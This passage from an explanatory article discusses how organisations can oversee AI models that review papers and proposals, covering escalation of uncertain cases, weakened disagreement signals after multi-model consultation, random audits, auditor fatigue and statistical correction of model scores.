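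The cost is time, since a reviewer who judges first has to read the whole submission instead of only checking the model's reasons.

Even a reviewer who judges first can give the model's agreement too much weight. Suppose half of a journal's submissions deserve rejection, and a reviewer and a model are each right 70% of the time. If their mistakes are independent and both recommend rejection, the chance that the paper deserves it is

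0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²) = 84%

If the model always makes the same mistakes as the reviewer, its agreement adds no information and the chance stays at 70%. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) uses the term "correlation neglect" for the failure to allow for this overlap. It separates the resulting loss of accuracy from the loss caused by giving the AI too little weight, because the two have different remedies. Developers can reduce the overlap by training the AI to supply what people lack, and organisations can help people learn how far to trust it.

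Zewe (2026), in *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively*, gives the example of a radiologist who takes an AI's agreement as confirmation of a wrong diagnosis. An editor could likewise be falsely reassured when a reviewer and a model both mark down a paper for being too unusual. Hiding the model's score from the reviewer prevents it from influencing the review, but both can still make the same mistake independently.

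### Escalating uncertain cases

Few organisations can afford to run a model and also have people judge every submission from scratch. Escalation reduces the number of human reviews by sending people only the cases where the model has low confidence. For this to work, most of the model's mistakes have to be in those cases, and people have to judge them more accurately than the model does.

In *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, Dooskin (2026) tested a model that predicts from screenshots which of two versions of a web page won an A/B test, and that can abstain. In an A/B test, a company shows the versions to different visitors and compares the results. Dooskin works for Squoosh, which sells such predictions, but the paper reports many failures as well as successes.

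Google's Gemini 3 Flash voted 16 to 20 times on each of 330 tests. The system predicted a winner only if the gap between the two vote counts was at least 60% of all votes, as with 16 to 4. It predicted a winner in 49% of the tests and abstained on the rest. Among tests with a statistically significant winner, kappa was 0.108 when the system had to predict every result and 0.311 when it could abstain.

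That improvement is uncertain because the 95% confidence interval for the second figure runs from 0.025 to 0.555, and the threshold was one of four that Dooskin examined afterwards. A further check on 109 tests, planned in advance, used a stricter rule that required unanimous votes. The system got 25 of its 33 predictions right, but always picking the new version of the page would have got 31 right. Kappa was −0.10. Dooskin treats the check as inconclusive because 33 predictions are too few.

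The system was not accurate, but its unanimous predictions were repeatable. On the 31 tests where the check overlapped with an earlier run's predictions, both runs picked the same winner every time.

Human experts might not have helped with the uncertain tests. When fifteen people with at least two years' experience of A/B testing predicted the results of 50 tests, they did no better than guessing (kappa −0.03), although they agreed with each other much more (0.53). An organisation should therefore check that its reviewers do better than the model on the escalated cases. This is harder for papers and proposals, which rarely have a known right answer, but the organisation can at least check whether two reviewers tend to agree when they judge the same case separately.

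### Discussion among models hides uncertainty

When several models or copies of a model vote, an organisation can escalate the cases on which they disagree. Disagreement is much less useful for this purpose if the models confer first. Nguyen, Kieu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal*, had three copies of a model answer medical exam questions, each in the role of a different specialist. Each copy voted, read a summary of all three analyses, and voted again.

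The table gives results for Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, on 1,272 questions from the US medical licensing exam. The last two rows follow from the study's figures if a person reviews every question on which the votes are split.

| | First votes | Votes after consultation |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with a unanimous vote | 81.2% | 96.8% |
| Unanimous votes that were right | 89.9% | 84.5% |
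| Questions sent to a person | 18.8% | 3.2% |
| Share of wrong answers that no person sees | about 52% | about 90% |

Consultation barely changed how often the system was right. It mainly turned split votes into unanimous ones, including many that were wrong. Across three models and two question sets, the AUC for detecting wrong answers from disagreement fell from 0.62–0.69 to 0.54–0.57, where 0.5 is chance.

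This happened because a copy that disagreed with the other two tended to switch to their answer whether or not its own was right. When its own answer was right, it switched to their wrong one in 59% to 72% of cases. In a simulation where copies switched only when they were wrong, agreement remained about as good a warning as before. Using three different models instead of three copies of one model didn't solve the problem.

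Nguyen and colleagues recommend using the first votes to decide which answers to escalate. On the US exam questions, answers that had been unanimous from the start were right 81% to 94% of the time. Answers that began as a two-to-one split and became unanimous were right only 58% to 63% of the time, although the final vote was the same in both cases. These questions have right answers, unlike most judgments of quality, but Shao's simulated groups also reached agreement too easily. The advice is easy to follow, since the system only has to save votes it already collects.

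### Random audits

Even with the first votes, about half of Qwen3-32B's wrong answers were unanimous. Escalation never sends those to a person, so an organisation also needs some checks that don't depend on the model's confidence. One such check is a random audit, in which people judge a sample of submissions chosen by chance.

The sample must include rejected submissions, because usually nobody else will look at them again.

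Suppose a model rejects 600 submissions and 30 of the rejections are wrong. Reviewers who check a random 60 of the rejections will find three of the wrong ones on average. They will miss all 30 about 4% of the time, because each wrong rejection has a 90% chance of staying out of the sample (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04).

An audit of this size gives only a rough estimate of the error rate. If it finds three mistakes in 60, the estimated rate is 5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 14%, or from about 6 to more than 80 of the 600 rejections. If it finds none, there could still be nearly 30 mistakes among the 600.

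An organisation can check more of the doubtful cases as long as it corrects for this afterwards. Suppose 100 of the 600 rejections were close to the acceptance line, and people check 30 of those and 30 of the other 500. They find six mistakes among the close cases and one among the others. The estimate for all 600 is

(6/30) × 100 + (1/30) × 500 = 37

Treating the 60 as a simple random sample would give an estimate of 70, because close cases make up half of the sample but only a sixth of the rejections. The single mistake among the clear rejections represents about 17 others, so the weighted estimate depends heavily on it.

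Auditors should not see the model's decision. In the MIT Solve experiment, people who saw no recommendation passed 76% of the applications that GPT-4 had rejected on subjective criteria, while people who saw its reasons passed only 45%. Showing auditors the reasons would therefore have made GPT-4 look much more accurate. Mixing accepted submissions with rejected ones helps hide the decision, because auditors can't assume that the model rejected everything they review.

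When an auditor disagrees with the model, the auditor may be wrong. The two NeurIPS committees disagreed about roughly a quarter of the papers, so some disagreement would occur even if the model were as good as a committee. Having two people judge each audited submission separately would show how much disagreement to expect.

An audit can also give people a reason to prefer one kind of mistake. *The Patent Lottery* (2026) uses language models to simulate patent examiners. In one condition, the simulated examiners learn that random audits check for grounds for rejection they missed, while applicants must appeal wrong rejections. Someone working under those rules has a reason to reject when in doubt. A journal that audits only its acceptances would give its staff the same reason to set a strict threshold.

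Auditors also get bored when they rarely find mistakes. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research in which an organisation has to pay people more to keep checking carefully as its AI becomes more reliable, because they check more correct outputs for each mistake they find. The researchers conclude that a manager may sensibly choose a less reliable AI because it keeps people engaged. A simpler solution might be to add some submissions with known flaws or known merits to the pile, much as the "la Caixa" Foundation added unflagged proposals in its trial. Auditors would find something more often, and the organisation could see whether they were paying attention.

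In the longer term, reviewers may lose their skill. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) argues that people need practice to stay competent at overseeing AI, and that AI now does the work that gave them this practice. Audits in which people judge whole submissions without the model's help would preserve some of that practice. Quick checks of a model's recommendation probably wouldn't, because the reviewer never has to form a judgment independently.

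### Correcting an average

Audit ratings can also correct a model's average score:

corrected average = model's average for all submissions + average of (human score − model score) in the audit sample

Suppose the model's scores average 3.8 across all submissions, and people score a randomly chosen audit sample 0.5 lower on average than the model does. The corrected average is 3.8 − 0.5 = 3.3. Because the sample is random, the average gap between human and model scores in it is a fair estimate of the gap across all submissions. Statisticians call the general method prediction-powered inference.

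Correcting the model's average with the audit gives a more precise estimate than averaging the audit's human scores alone when the differences between human and model scores vary less than the human scores themselves. Suppose human scores have a standard deviation of 1 and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.6. With 100 audited submissions, the average human score has a standard error of 1 / √100 = 0.10. If the model has scored many thousands of submissions, the corrected average has a standard error of about 0.6 / √100 = 0.06. An organisation using only human scores would need about 280 ratings to match that.

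The correction fixes a group's average score but not the decision on any one submission. Suppose a model gives two papers a 4 each, and human reviewers would give them 2.5 and 4.5. The human scores are 0.5 lower on average, so the correction subtracts 0.5 from each model score. Both papers then get 3.5, which is the right average but the wrong score for each paper, and the editor still can't tell which is better. The correction also leaves the ranking of all the other papers unchanged.

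The average difference between human and model scores must also come from the group being corrected. If a model overrates physics papers by 1 point and scores history papers correctly, and the two subjects are equally common, the average difference across both is −0.5. Adding that to every model score would leave the physics average half a point too high and make the history average half a point too low. A funder that wants to compare subjects therefore needs an audit sample from each.

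Pass/fail decisions need a different formula. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds a model judge's error rates into the estimate instead of treating its answers as correct. In the simplest version of this idea, the true share of submissions that deserve to pass is

(share the model passes − false-pass rate) / (true-pass rate − false-pass rate)

The true-pass rate is the share of good submissions that the model passes, and the false-pass rate is the share of bad ones it passes. If the model passes 40% of all submissions, with a true-pass rate of 80% and a false-pass rate of 20%, the share of submissions that are actually good is (0.40 − 0.20) / (0.80 − 0.20) = 33%. This calculation, too, corrects only the total and does not identify which passes were wrong.

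### How many human ratings a model can save

The number of human ratings saved depends on the correlation r between the model's scores and people's. If model scores cost almost nothing and the correction weights them optimally, the organisation still needs a fraction of about 1 − r² of the human ratings it would otherwise need for an equally precise average. A correlation of 0.2, roughly what GPT-4o-mini achieved on the full pool of ICLR papers, saves only 4% of the ratings. GPT-5 Pro's correlation of 0.517 with The Unjournal's experts would save 27%. Saving half requires a correlation of 0.71.

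Dorner, Nastl and Hardt proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (2025) that if an AI judge is no more accurate than the model it judges, no method of correcting the judge's answers can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half.

Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly, and a judge is right about 90% of those answers. In the best case, the judge flags all ten wrong answers in every 100, but also flags ten right ones. The 80 unflagged answers are all right, so they leave no uncertainty. Each of the 20 flagged answers is as likely to be right as wrong, so its variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The average variance is then 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05 with the judge, compared with 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 without it. For the same precision, people would therefore still have to label 0.05 / 0.09 = 56% as many randomly chosen answers as without the judge. If the model and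 the judge were both right 99% of the time, the figure would be 50.5%.

Wrong answers become rarer as a model improves. A judge that makes mistakes as often as the model will raise at least as many false alarms as there are real errors, unless it misses some of those errors, which is worse. This limit matters most for the newest models, because there may be no clearly better judge.

The theorem concerns labels for AI answers, so it doesn't directly limit the use of models to judge papers or proposals. But the formula with r² does apply to that use, and most correlations in studies of model reviewers are well below 0.71, so a funder that wants an accurate average will usually still need more than half of the human ratings.

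### What sixty reviews can find

The three methods find different mistakes. Suppose again that 30 of a model's 600 rejections are wrong. The model was unsure about 60 of the 600, and those 60 include half of the wrong rejections, which is close to the share in Nguyen and colleagues' results before consultation. The editor can have 60 rejections reviewed, and the reviewers always judge correctly.

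| Use of the 60 reviews | Wrong rejections found | What the editor misses |
|---|---|---|
| Escalate the 60 uncertain rejections | 15 | The 15 confident mistakes, and any sign that they exist |
| Audit 60 random rejections | 3 on average | About 27 mistakes, although the audit gives a rough estimate of the total |
| Use the same audit to correct the model's average | No more than the audit | The same 27 mistakes, although the average score is now about right |

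Escalation is best for rescuing particular submissions, but an editor who only escalates might think the model had made 15 mistakes when it had made 30. If the editor split the reviews equally between escalation and a random audit of the other 540 rejections, they would find about eight mistakes. The audit would miss all 15 confident mistakes about 42% of the time, so finding none in a single round would not be reassuring. Over four similar rounds, the chance of missing them every time would fall to about 3%.

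Real reviewers also make mistakes, and none of these methods will find a good submission that both the model and the reviewers undervalue. An organisation can find some of those only by tracking what happens to rejected work, as Cortes and Lawrence did when they looked up the later citations of papers that NeurIPS had rejected.
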